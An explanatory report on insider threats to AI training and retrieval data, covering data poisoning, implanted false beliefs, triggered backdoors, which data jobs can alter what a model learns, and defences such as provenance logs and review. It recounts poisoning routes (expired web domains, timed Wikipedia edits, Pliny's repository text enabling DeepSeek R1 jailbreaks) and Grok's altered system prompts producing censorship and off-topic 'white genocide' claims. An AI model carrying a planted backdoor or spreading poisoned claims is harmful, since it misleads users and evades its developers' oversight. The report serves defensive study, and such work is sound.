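# Insider threats to AI training and retrieval data: which jobs can introduce false information, and how developers can prevent and detect it

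## What is an insider threat to a model's data?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from text that people have collected, written, rated or generated. An insider threat to that data is the risk that someone with permission to handle it will corrupt it, deliberately or carelessly, causing the model to give false or harmful answers. The threat extends to the documents a model searches while answering, because a bad document can cause even a well-trained model to give a bad answer.

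Security specialists call the deliberate form data poisoning, which means adding, changing or removing data so that a model learns something its developer did not intend. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses the term for an adversary's insertion or modification of training samples. The definition should also include removal, because deleting correct documents can leave a wrong one with nothing to contradict it.

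### How one wrong date reaches a user

Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas in 1494. Suppose someone with access to a chatbot's data changes the year to 1499. The error could reach users by five routes.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer gathers a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). In the process, the model learns the patterns of the language and many facts. A page with the wrong year, 1499, is one document among a vast number, and it competes with every page that has the right year. Finding out how many such pages it takes to change the model's answer requires experiments.

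A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training, the later stages that turn it into an assistant, uses far less data, which the developer chooses more carefully. It often begins with people writing good replies to sample questions, which the model learns to imitate. NIST's diagram of the process labels the web text low in quality and large in quantity, and these example replies high in quality and small in quantity. If a writer puts 1499 into a reply, the error becomes part of the material that the developer treats as a standard.

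Preference data records which of two or more model answers a rater judged better. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then uses its scores to make the assistant more likely to give high-scoring answers. A rater can favour the wrong year without writing any false text, by marking the 1499 answer above the 1494 answer. But the wrong year has to appear in one of the answers first, and each rating is one of many, so a rater has less control over any single fact than the person who writes the example answers.

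Developers also train on synthetic data, which are examples written by a model, and can do so at either stage. Somebody supplies the instructions and source facts, and a program reuses them as often as the developer wants. If the source facts contain 1499, the model will repeat the error in textbook passages, quiz questions and dialogues, worded differently each time, so the list of source facts is the sensible place to check.

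The last route is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which involves no training. Software searches a collection of documents (a knowledge base) for passages relevant to the user's question and places them in the model's input beside the question. The model then composes its answer from them. An archivist who changes the Tordesillas entry to 1499 changes the next answer that draws on it, but not the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Correcting the entry fixes later answers just as quickly, whereas a wrong date learned in training stays until the developer trains the model again. The user gets the same wrong year either way, but strictly speaking changing the entry is not data poisoning, because the model has learned nothing from it.

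### Malicious, careless, or somebody else entirely

For a model's data, an insider is an employee, contractor or member of a vendor's staff with authorised access to a developer's or supplier's systems. The definition includes suppliers because, as NIST notes, different organisations often handle data collection, training, deployment and application development.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes a broader official definition for organisations of every kind. *Defining Insider Threats* counts as an insider anyone who has or had permission to use an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, so a former employee who remembers how the systems work is included. CISA defines the threat as the potential for that person to use the access or knowledge to do harm, even unintentionally.

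CISA sorts cases largely by intent. Negligent insiders know the rules and ignore them. Accidental ones make honest mistakes, such as opening an infected attachment, and intentional ones, whom CISA also calls malicious, act for gain or out of a grievance. CISA adds collusive threats, where an insider works with an outside party, and third-party threats from contractors and vendors. In a careless version of the Tordesillas case, a curator imports an old spreadsheet with a typing error and skips the required comparison with a reference work, so the model learns 1499. Poisoning takes intent, so this doesn't count as poisoning, but the finished model may be no different than if she had introduced the error deliberately.

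CISA's list has no separate category for an account that someone else has taken over. An employee who clicks a link in a phishing email is an accidental insider, but the outsider who then logs in with her password was never authorized to use the system. Security vendors tend to treat account takeovers as a separate category. In comments included in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust divides insider incidents into malicious, negligent and compromised.

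This distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Stronger login checks hinder someone using stolen credentials, but not a malicious curator who has legitimate access. Having a second person review each change to the data has some chance of catching either of them, as well as typing errors. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* warns that an attacker with stolen credentials may initially resemble the employee, and advises agencies to watch for accounts that connect to unfamiliar systems or depart from their normal workflow. This advice works better against the attacker than the curator. She can put a false date into files she edits every day, so reviewing the change itself is more useful against her.

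It is a little unclear how far official guidance on insider threats covers training data. CISA revised its general guide to insider threats in September 2026, and Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that the new text warns of privileged insiders who could poison training data or alter a model's parameters. But Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* and SecureWorld both describe the AI material as covering only AI used to manipulate or deceive. The earlier *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, is clearer. It tells whoever acquires data for an AI system to secure it against insiders from the moment it arrives.

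### Unaltered is a different aim from secret

Information security distinguishes confidentiality, which means keeping data secret, from integrity, which means keeping it unaltered. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, apply this distinction to AI, where stealing a model's parameters breaks confidentiality and tampering with the model or its training data breaks integrity.

Data can be secret or unaltered without being both. Anyone can download a public encyclopedia, and a developer can still confirm that a copy matches the published version with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. The code will almost certainly be different if anyone alters the file. A private dataset may remain unseen outside the company even though one of the dozen people with editing rights has changed a date in it. Encryption doesn't prevent that change, because the system decrypts the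 file for authorized editors.

Integrity is also harder to define when the suspect is an insider. The definition that NSA takes from the US intelligence community requires that data in movement "has verifiably not been changed unexpectedly". An insider's edit counts as expected because it comes from a permitted account through the usual tool. If the system computes the hash after the edit, a false date the insider entered will pass every later hash check, since a matching hash shows only that the file is the same as before, not that it was right. According to the NSA guidance, content credentials, which are signed information on a file's origin and edits, also cannot establish by themselves that the content is true.

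A provenance record narrows this gap by logging where a piece of data came from, who or what changed it, and when. NSA and its partners recommend that the person who makes a revision sign it, and that developers keep the log in a form that people can add to but not rewrite. The signature identifies the account that changed the date to 1499, but someone still has to look up the treaty to check whether that date is correct.

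Banerjee and Aarne argue that government and industry pay too little attention to integrity. They say the research organisation RAND has a framework for keeping model parameters secret, but they find no equivalent for integrity that maps the threats, sets security levels and gives concrete defensive advice. They somewhat overstate this gap for training data, since the NSA guidance is mostly about hashes, signatures and provenance tracking. But the gap is real, because that guidance is written mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations and sets no graded security levels for the companies that build the largest models.

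### Three things tampering can do to a model

The crudest outcome is a general loss of quality. Corrupted data may cause a model to confuse all kinds of dates or write worse code. Banerjee and Aarne call this model sabotage when it is deliberate, and consider it relatively straightforward to detect because developers already measure performance and can see a drop in the scores.

An implanted false belief is narrower. It is a false claim that a model states and reasons from after training, with no special cue needed. ("Belief" is shorthand for a pattern in the model's answers and implies nothing about whether models have minds.) A model with the false Tordesillas date gives 1499 to anyone who asks. If asked whether Spain and Portugal had agreed on their line before Vasco da Gama reached India in 1498, it answers no. A tester has to ask the second question because a model that had only memorised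 one wrong sentence might well get it right.

The nearest official category is data poisoning via inaccurate information, the NSA guidance's term for intentionally inserting false or misleading statements into training data. The term describes what goes into the dataset. Only tests on the trained model can show whether it has learned such a statement and reasons from it.

A model with such a belief gives the wrong answer consistently, so one question about Tordesillas may reveal it, but the tester has to think to ask it. A single wrong date barely changes an overall accuracy score. Banerjee and Aarne note that evaluators can uncover political slant by questioning a model repeatedly on sensitive topics. An implanted date is harder to find this way because it affects fewer topics. A developer can improve the chance of finding such errors by drawing test questions from reference works on the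 subjects where an error would do the most damage.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. A model with a backdoor would give the correct year for the treaty, 1494, to almost everybody, and the false year, 1499, only to users whose question contained the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a multi-year research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, describes such behaviours as dormant during normal testing. Even a test question about the treaty itself would get the right answer if it lacked the trigger. According to the report, removing a backdoor without harming the model's ordinary performance is also still an unsolved problem. The methods the programme's teams tried reduce the threat, but a defender cannot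 be certain that nothing is left. Developers therefore have good reason to catch the tampered record before training.

An investigator cannot always tell from the model alone whether someone tampered with its data. Reese and colleagues found that models often learn false shortcuts from ordinary training data, such as an association between cows and grassy backgrounds, and that an attacker could exploit these much like a planted trigger. An investigator who finds odd behaviour therefore needs the provenance record to distinguish a planted trigger from an accidental shortcut.

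### What an outsider has to hope for

Anybody can publish a web page that dates the treaty to 1499, but the page affects the model only if a crawler collects it, the developer's filters let it through, and it lands in the portion of text that the developer uses. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation.

Outsiders can sometimes poison training data too. The NSA guidance summarises 2023 research on datasets that consist partly of lists of web addresses. Some of the listed domains had expired, and an attacker could often buy enough of them to poison a dataset effectively for roughly $1,000. The guidance also cites an estimate that malicious edits timed to Wikipedia's regular snapshots could affect up to 6.5% of it. To defend against the first attack, the compiler of a list can store a hash of each item so that anyone who downloads it later can discard whatever has changed.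 Wikipedia could defend against the second by varying the order in which it captures articles and holding edits for review before releasing a snapshot.

Insiders can reach data that outsiders usually can't. Most post-training data comes from private sources, so an attacker generally needs inside access to reach it, according to Banerjee and Aarne. The exceptions they give are public datasets and users' ratings of a chatbot's answers, if the company trains on those ratings. Similarly, a RAG system that searches the open web can retrieve a page written by an outsider, but adding false information to a company's internal collection requires editing rights.

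The insider may also be able to confirm that a record entered the dataset and to read the filter rules. Banerjee and Aarne think it likely that post-training data gets less rigorous vetting than web text, because companies expect attacks from the internet and may underestimate the threat from their own staff. They cite no measurements for this judgement. If they are right, developers can address part of the problem fairly cheaply by checking private data at least as strictly as web text and denying the people who supply it access to the filter settings.

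An insider, however, acts under an account that can be traced to a person and risks prosecution, while the author of a web page may never be found. The smaller datasets are also easier to inspect than web data, because a team can read a few thousand example answers in full. How much an insider can change depends on their job. A rater who sees two answers at a time can change far less than an engineer who can edit the file where the ratings are stored.

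## Which jobs can change what a model learns or retrieves?

The reach of one person's changes depends partly on the dataset's size, and large developers seldom publish that figure. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute and its academic partners built a family of language models, and the team released the data and code for every stage.

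Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages. The team then ran a shorter stage called midtraining, with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding. Post-training used far less data. For Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before it answers, the team used about 2.27 million example answers and 200,000 pairs of better and worse answers, followed by reinforcement learning on 104,869 tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Other projects are bigger. Alibaba, for example, trained its comparable Qwen 3 model on about six times as many tokens.

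A recipe like this lists what went into a model, but not who could edit each file. Closed developers, which keep their data private, disclose little about how many people do each job, who employs them or what they can change. The Olmo 3 figures in the table below are real, but the last two columns describe common arrangements that an auditor would have to confirm at each company.

| Job | What the person can alter | How much one change reaches | Who else normally sees it | Does a log tie it to a name? |
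|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sourcing and filtering | Which sites and datasets go in, which pages come out, how often a page repeats | Up to the whole web collection, which is billions of documents in Olmo 3 | Other data engineers, if the team reviews code changes | Usually for code; less reliably for files that someone copies by hand |
| Labelling | The answer, rating or correction on assigned items | One item; a few thousand over a project | Reviewers who check a sample; other labellers, where assignments overlap | To a worker number, which only the employer may be able to match to a person |
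| Writing labelling guidelines | The rules that labellers apply | Every item the rule covers | Every labeller on the project | Yes, if editing the document requires a personal account |
| Quality assurance | Answer keys, labellers' accuracy scores, decisions to accept or reject work | One batch, or everything a labeller has submitted | Project managers; labellers who appeal | Yes, if the log covers answer keys as well as decisions |
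| Synthetic data building | Source facts, instructions, choice of generating model | Every example the instructions produce; one Olmo 3 set has 101 million | Code reviewers; few people read the output | Yes, if the team keeps instructions and source facts under version control |
| Building graders | Scoring code, reference answers, instructions to a judging model | Every task of that type; 30,186 maths tasks in Olmo 3 Think | Other engineers | Usually, through the code repository |
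| Knowledge base curation | Documents, their dates, which version counts as current | No training examples; every later answer that draws on the document | The document's owner; users who open the source | Usually for single edits; often not for bulk imports |
| Work at an outside supplier | Any of the training data above, before delivery | From one item to the whole delivery | The supplier's managers; the developer sees the finished file | The supplier may hold the only record with names |

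A person's job title doesn't fully show what they can access. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives can often override security controls and justify unusual access as a business need. Junior engineers may have direct access to training pipelines and attract less attention. An audit should therefore start with the system's permissions and then identify who holds them.

### Choosing and filtering the text

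The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Software dropped addresses on a blocklist, pages that were too short or too long, spam, and text in other languages, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates cut the total to 9.7 billion. Nobody can read a collection of that size, so the people who write the filtering rules make nearly all the decisions about what stays.

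One entry in a blocklist can remove every page of a website. A reviewer who samples the finished dataset is unlikely to notice, because the sample includes only pages that were kept. To catch this, a developer can count the pages removed from each site before and after every rule change, and have a second person check the sites with the largest differences.

The team also trained a small classifier to score each page for quality. Its examples of good text came from several public collections, including chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from Reddit. The scores helped determine how many copies of a page went into training. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the lowest-scoring 40% of pages on a topic are removed and the top 5% appear seven times. Whoever picks the examples of good text therefore has some influence over how often each page appears in training.

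Changing the quality classifier affects many pages at once, but it is a poor way to change a single fact. The classifier works from words and short phrases, so a page that dates the Treaty of Tordesillas to 1499 would score about the same as one with the correct year. The larger concern is a change that favours one sort of source across a whole subject. A developer can look for this by comparing the mix of sources before and after each new version of the classifier.

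Choosing an existing dataset can matter just as much. About a third of Olmo 3 Think's example answers (752,997) respond to maths questions from one public collection. The team tested candidate datasets by adding up to 100,000 examples from each category to a fixed base set, training a model on the result and comparing its benchmark scores. This is a sensible way to test whether a dataset helps, but a few wrong dates would hardly change the scores. Checking a sample of factual claims against a reference work could catch some errors that the benchmarks miss.

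### One labeller against one guideline

Someone who writes a labelling guideline can affect more data than a single labeller, who works on one item at a time, because all the labellers follow the guideline. In an invented example, a developer collects 500,000 comparisons, in each of which a labeller picks the better of two answers. One labeller handles 2,000 of them (0.4%), while a guideline on history questions applies to 50,000 (10%).

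It is fairer to compare the guideline author and the labeller by how many verdicts each can change than by how many comparisons each covers. The guideline covers 50,000 comparisons, 25 times as many as the labeller's 2,000, but most would come out the same under an altered rule. Even if the labeller falsifies all of hers, the guideline author has the larger effect if the altered rule reverses more than 4% of the 50,000. If it reverses 10%, 5,000 verdicts will be wrong, most of them entered by honest labellers.

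The difference is greater for a single fact. Suppose that 50 of the comparisons concern the Treaty of Tordesillas (another invented number). If the developer assigns work at random, the labeller will get 0.2 of them on average, so she will most likely see none. A guideline that wrongly gives the year as 1499 applies to all 50. Random assignment is an easy way to protect against a dishonest labeller, but it does not protect against a false rule in the guidelines.

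Having several people rate each comparison has the same limit. With three labellers and a majority vote, two honest labellers overrule a dishonest one. But all three have read the same guideline, so a false rule in it leads them to the same wrong rating, and the project's agreement statistics may even improve.

A guideline author has a harder time hiding false information than a rater does, because everyone on the project can read the guideline and someone may notice an error such as a wrong treaty date. A bad rating sits among thousands of others. Developers can make errors in guidelines easier to catch by requiring a source for every factual statement, having a second person approve each change, and letting labellers report a doubtful rule to someone other than its author.

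In the Olmo 3 project, a few decisions affected millions of documents, though there is no suggestion of wrongdoing. The team wanted to keep private records, such as bank statements, out of a collection of 156 million PDFs. Human annotators helped identify the types of document that people do not intend to publish. Two of Google's Gemma models then examined the documents, and the team applied rules to the results, which removed 4.9% of the collection, or nearly 8 million documents. Misjudging a type of document could have removed many good documents or kept many private ones, whereas an annotator's mistake about a single document would have affected only that document.

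Quality assurance staff have similar authority. They often write gold questions, which are tasks with known answers that a developer mixes into a labeller's work to measure accuracy. If the answer key has 1499, labellers who correctly choose 1494 lose marks, and the developer may discard their other work or stop employing them. The damage then extends to items unrelated to the treaty. A gold question that many otherwise accurate labellers get wrong is a warning sign. Someone who didn't write the question should check its answer before anybody is penalised for it.

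### Building synthetic data and graders

Someone who builds synthetic data rarely handles individual examples, but their output can make up much of a training stage. More than half of the tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining data came from datasets that Ettinger and colleagues classify as synthetic. For one of these datasets, the team chose academic forums on Reddit and used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to rewrite posts and comments as multiple-choice questions. That dataset contributed 101 million items to the final mix. Another contains 16.3 million items, made up of reading-comprehension questions that a Qwen model generated from Wikipedia passages.

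To build a set of maths problems, the team generated 100 new problems from each of 7,500 originals. An error in one original could recur in 100 new problems, and an error in the instructions could recur in all 750,000. Reading the output would be slow, but a colleague can read the instructions in minutes. The Olmo team has published many of its instructions. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each example. If the record also identifies the source passage and the version of the instructions, an investigator who finds one bad example can pull out all the others with the same origin.

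Graders are even smaller. In Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning, one program marks the maths tasks, giving 1 if the model's answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. A wrong reference answer rewards a mistake on one task, but a fault in the program could affect all 30,186 maths tasks, and would do so repeatedly because the model attempts each task several times. A separate grader runs test cases for coding tasks. For the 21,387 general chat tasks, where there may be no single right answer, another model scores the response between 0 and 1.

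Engineers can test a grader more easily than they can test a person's judgement. Before they accept a new version, they can run both the old and new versions on the same stored answers and look at every score that differs. This exposes a harmful change, but not a fault that was there from the start. To find an original fault, people who did not write the grader need to mark a sample of answers by hand.

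### When a model does the labelling

To build Olmo 3 Think's preference data, the team had two Qwen 3 models answer each prompt, one with 32 billion parameters and a much weaker one with 0.6 billion. It labeled the larger model's answer as the better one, without using human raters. A single decision about which two models to use therefore determined which answer was preferred in all 200,000 pairs.

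When a developer replaces labellers with a model, whoever configures the model gains control over the labels. That person chooses the model and its version, writes its instructions and sets the score an answer needs to pass. In the invented example, a model that labelled all 500,000 comparisons would apply an altered history rule to all 50,000 comparisons the rule covers. A labeller who knew the date might have complained about the rule, but a model may just apply it, and does so more consistently than a large group of people would.

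Using a model to label comparisons also helps the defender, because an auditor can restore last month's instructions, label the same comparisons again and examine every verdict that has changed. An auditor can't do this with human labellers who have moved on to other work and never wrote down their reasons. Repeating the labelling requires the developer to keep the exact version of the model as well as the instructions, which is difficult if an outside company runs the model and later withdraws it.

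The people who built a labelling model can also influence the data it labels. The Olmo team used models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI to write, screen or judge its data, and had no control over who handled those models' training data. Some inherited traits are obvious enough to filter out. The team removed example answers that contained too many Chinese characters or whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values, which gave whoever defined those values considerable authority over the data. A single false date would be harder to spot. Developers could catch some of these errors by having models from two unrelated companies label the same sample and sending disagreements to a person, but this would miss any mistake that both models share.

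### Maintaining a knowledge base

A curator's edit to a knowledge base can affect the system's answers only when it retrieves the edited document, which could happen thousands of times a day or never. A developer can use retrieval logs to find the most frequently retrieved documents and require a second person to review changes to them.

Users can check retrieved documents, unlike training data. If the system links to its sources, a reader can open the Tordesillas entry, but she will find the altered text there and need another reference to know it is wrong. Document systems commonly keep a version history that shows which account made each edit. However, bulk imports often run under a shared account, so the history shows only that an import took place. Developers can fix this fairly easily by requiring the software to record who started each import and from which file.

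### Does private data get less checking?

Several of these jobs deal mainly with post-training data. Olmo 3 gives at most mixed support to Banerjee and Aarne's view that this data probably gets less vetting than web text.

The Olmo team ran many checks on its example answers. It discarded those with unclear licences or incomplete reasoning, ran test cases on code and verified that answers followed precise instructions. It also sorted examples by topic and removed any that overlapped with its benchmarks. In some respects these checks were stricter than those for web pages, whose claims were not comparably tested for correctness.

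But these checks are meant to make the data useful, and a helpful, well-written answer containing the year 1499 could pass them all. The Allen Institute also relied heavily on public datasets and has released the result, so outsiders can look for mistakes. A company that buys private answers from contractors may check them more or less carefully, but outsiders can't tell unless the company discloses what it does. To test Banerjee and Aarne's judgement, an auditor could ask what share of each dataset's factual claims someone other than the supplier has checked, and against what source.

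### Staff at outside suppliers

A security lapse at Scale AI, a company that prepares and labels training data for AI developers, exposed some of the material that suppliers handle. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Business Insider found the company had kept project files in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Business Insider's journalists reviewed 85 documents totalling thousands of pages, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for work on Google's chatbot Bard, labelled audio clips for Meta and a set of 700 prompts for an xAI project.

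Anyone with the link could also edit some of the files. It is unclear whether these included the instruction manuals, and Ticong reports that files were exposed but not that anyone tampered with them. If the manuals were editable, people outside the project could have changed the instructions just as a guideline author can, and the revision history might not have identified them if they did not have to sign in. Other spreadsheets rated contractors as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and contractors told the journalists that outsiders could also edit some of the documents about workers. Changing a rating could affect whose work the supplier trusts. Scale AI said that it was investigating and had disabled public sharing of documents from its systems. This keeps outsiders from editing the files, but employees and contractors with permission to edit a manual can still do so.

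The developer usually receives a finished file, perhaps with a worker number beside each item, while the supplier keeps the list of names and the earlier versions of the guideline. A developer can require the supplier by contract to verify each worker's identity, keep records that match numbers to people, and deliver every version of the guideline with the data. It can then check a sample itself. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to give data from outside companies extra scrutiny, but they say researchers still have to work out how a supplier could prove that its data is intact, for instance with a chain-of-custody record that an auditor can inspect.

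Background checks on staff are another possible safeguard. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 AI leaders, officials and other experts. Its agenda includes vetting people who have access to sensitive AI capabilities, but participants did not rate vetting among their ten most important priorities. Such vetting could easily leave out a contractor who writes history answers from home, so a developer that wants to include these contractors would need to require it in its contract with the supplier.

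## Has an insider done this, and how likely is it?

Many people at AI developers and their suppliers could corrupt a model's data, but in the best-known cases of insiders interfering with AI systems, there is no evidence that anyone falsified training data or a knowledge base. An intern at ByteDance disrupted a colleague's training runs, and xAI says an employee rewrote its chatbot's instructions.

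### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024 and sued him that November. According to TechNode, the company alleged that he had tampered with a research project's model training in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. ByteDance had first left the matter to his university, but went to court after he repeatedly denied involvement. It asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

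Posts on Chinese social media put the damage as high as $10 million, according to *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024). ByteDance called claims about 8,000 GPUs (the processors that train models) and losses in the tens of millions "seriously exaggerated". It also said the intern's actions had not affected its online business, commercial projects or large models.

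The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and forfeit all his wages, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng that relays Bloomberg's reading of the ruling. The payment is a sixteenth of the damages ByteDance claimed. ByteDance's appeal was still under way in mid-October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

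Tian now admits that he did wrong but rejects the word "poisoning", which Chinese media often use for the case. In a podcast interview in October 2026, he said that another intern had been stopping colleagues' programs and that managers had not stepped in. According to *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (杨, 2026), Tian had a GPT model write a program that made that intern's jobs stop or hang, and he says he used it about five times in roughly ten days.

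People who say they witnessed the events give a different account in their own document. They say the interference lasted four months and affected two projects, one of them a video generator that mattered to the company's strategy. 凤凰网 looked into three people who had signed the document and found that two were joint first authors on the video project. This makes the document more likely to be genuine, but doesn't settle whose account is right. A log of who stopped each job, and when, would settle most of the dispute. Developers can set up the software that schedules training runs so that only a job's owner or an administrator can stop that job.

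Stopping a job wastes computing time and other people's work, but it doesn't give a model false examples to learn from. Banerjee and Aarne consider attacks on training infrastructure quite plausible, but leave them out of their threat assessment, which deals with tampering that changes the model itself.

### Grok's altered instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice blamed an employee in 2025 for a change to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places ahead of each conversation. As with a knowledge base, editing it changes the answers straight away.

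In February, Grok's instructions were to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had made the change without asking for confirmation.

The second change took effect at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began replying to questions about baseball and video games by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim the country's government strongly denies. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. According to Newsday (2025), xAI said an employee had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and the company's code review had been "circumvented".

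xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. It also said it would set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

Outsiders had reason to doubt xAI's explanation. The answers echoed views that Musk had often expressed, and The Decoder asked whether someone was steering Grok deliberately. If a manager ordered the change, it was company policy, not an insider threat. The Decoder also pointed to tests from April, in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump although xAI said the prompt had not changed, and suspected that the company was using other controls, perhaps further training. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders check whether an employee has changed it, but doesn't let them check the training data.

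People noticed the May change within hours because Grok's answers were so out of place. Golbeck thought that whoever wrote the instruction had mistakenly made the claim come up far more often than intended. If Grok had repeated it only to people asking about South Africa, fewer users would have seen anything odd. Reviewing changes before they go live is a better safeguard than waiting for complaints, provided nobody can skip the review.

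### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, is a clearer case of attempted data poisoning but a weaker case of an insider threat. Its organisers give website owners links to faulty code to hide in their pages, hoping that AI companies' crawlers will collect it. Futurism reports that the organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and say they want to "inflict damage" on it.

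An unnamed source told The Register, a technology news site, that the campaign's members work for major US AI companies. Futurism repeats the claim without confirming it. Even if the claim is true, the campaign works through public websites, a route open to anyone, and there is no suggestion that its members touched their employers' data. An employee afraid of being caught might well prefer that route. The defence is to filter this material like any other web text and to test collected code before training on it. Futurism leaves open whether companies will manage to filter it out.

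The real-world poisoning case that Banerjee and Aarne describe was also the work of an outsider. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get around the model's safety rules by exploiting what it had learned from this text. Pliny worked alone and didn't need access to DeepSeek's systems.

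### Theft and eavesdropping

Insiders at AI companies have misused their access in other ways. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. He had stolen thousands of pages about Google's AI technology to benefit China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The case shows that an insider at a leading developer could take a great deal of sensitive material, but copying files does not alter them.

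In a more recent case, prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of secret recording, not tampering. They allege that he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested him on 9 October 2026, and he has pleaded not guilty to the single charge, intercepting oral communications. According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, the complaint alleges that he had no authorisation to enter the room and that he used a productivity tool to look up executives' locations and their meetings with outside partners.

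UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* reports that OpenAI said it had no indication of improper access to model parameters, source code or customer data. In November prosecutors said they knew of no evidence of espionage or stolen trade secrets, but one of them later told the court that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that the judge released him on bail and said there was "no spy story" for now. The court has set the trial for 20 January 2027.

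If the complaint is right about the searches, the engineer could learn a good deal about matters outside their work with an ordinary staff account. Employees could learn about datasets and filter rules in the same way, so developers have reason to limit what internal search tools show each person. But the case is not evidence that anyone has altered data.

### Why would an insider do it?

Banerjee and Aarne give three motives for insiders: recruitment by a foreign state, ideology and personal grievance. ByteDance's account of the Tian case fits the third motive. Poison Fountain's aims are ideological, but its members may not be insiders.

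OpenAI has warned staff that competitors and governments might approach them with money or romance, and employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. A security consultant adds that spies may also look for personal secrets to use as blackmail. These warnings are about protecting company secrets, but a foreign agency that had recruited a data engineer could ask the engineer to alter a dataset instead of copying it.

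Banerjee and Aarne doubt that criminals would use poisoning to make money, since they could sell stolen parameters or demand a ransom instead. They consider whether someone could profit by biasing a model's view of particular shares, but think the effect on the market would be too unpredictable and the trades too likely to attract regulators. They worry more about executives, who might be tempted to make a very powerful system secretly loyal to themselves.

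This list fits engineers and executives better than labellers. A contractor paid by the task might invent answers to finish sooner, without caring what the model learns. Checks on foreign ties or political views wouldn't identify that person, but a reviewer who compares a sample of answers with reference works might.

### Why is there no confirmed case?

None of these cases shows an employee or labeller deliberately falsifying the training data or knowledge base of a frontier developer (one that builds the most capable models). These are a few prominent cases, so there could be others.

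Insider tampering with training and retrieval data may be rare. An insider who wants to do damage can usually find a quicker way, such as stopping a training run or editing a prompt, and one who wants money can steal. Poisoned data takes longer to have an effect and might not have one at all.

Companies may also keep incidents quiet. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 but confirmed it publicly only in October, after rumours had spread online. xAI explained the May change to Grok after users had already posted the answers widely on X. ByteDance disclosed more in a bulletin on misconduct in the second quarter of 2026. It dismissed 114 employees in mainland China, referred eight of them to the judicial authorities and sued six, according to IT之家's *字节跳动通报 2026 年二季度内部违规案例* (2026). Most of the cases the bulletin describes are leaks, and none involves altered training data, but it describes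 only a few of the 114. Regulators could ask companies to count data tampering separately. For incidents that companies won't publish, Banerjee and Aarne propose a centre where AI developers and US security agencies would share information about threats.

The last possibility is that nobody notices. One false date in a large dataset doesn't disrupt anyone's work the way off-topic answers and stopped jobs do. Randy Watt, whose firm sells security assessments, told the Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". He was talking about spies, and the article gives no data to support the ratio.

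The lack of publicly known cases proves little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose ten insiders have falsified data at large developers, and that the developers detect one case in five and disclose one in four of those. Each case then has a 5% chance of becoming public, and the chance that none does is about 60% (0.95 to the tenth power). If developers detected four in five and disclosed half of those, the chance that none became public would fall to 0.6%.

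The lack of a public case would be reassuring only if developers were good at finding tampering and willing to report it. The rarity of tampering probably explains part of this lack, but nobody can say how much. Developers could find out more by comparing a random sample of records that staff or suppliers have edited with the original sources, and publishing the result even if they find no tampering.

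### Estimates of likelihood

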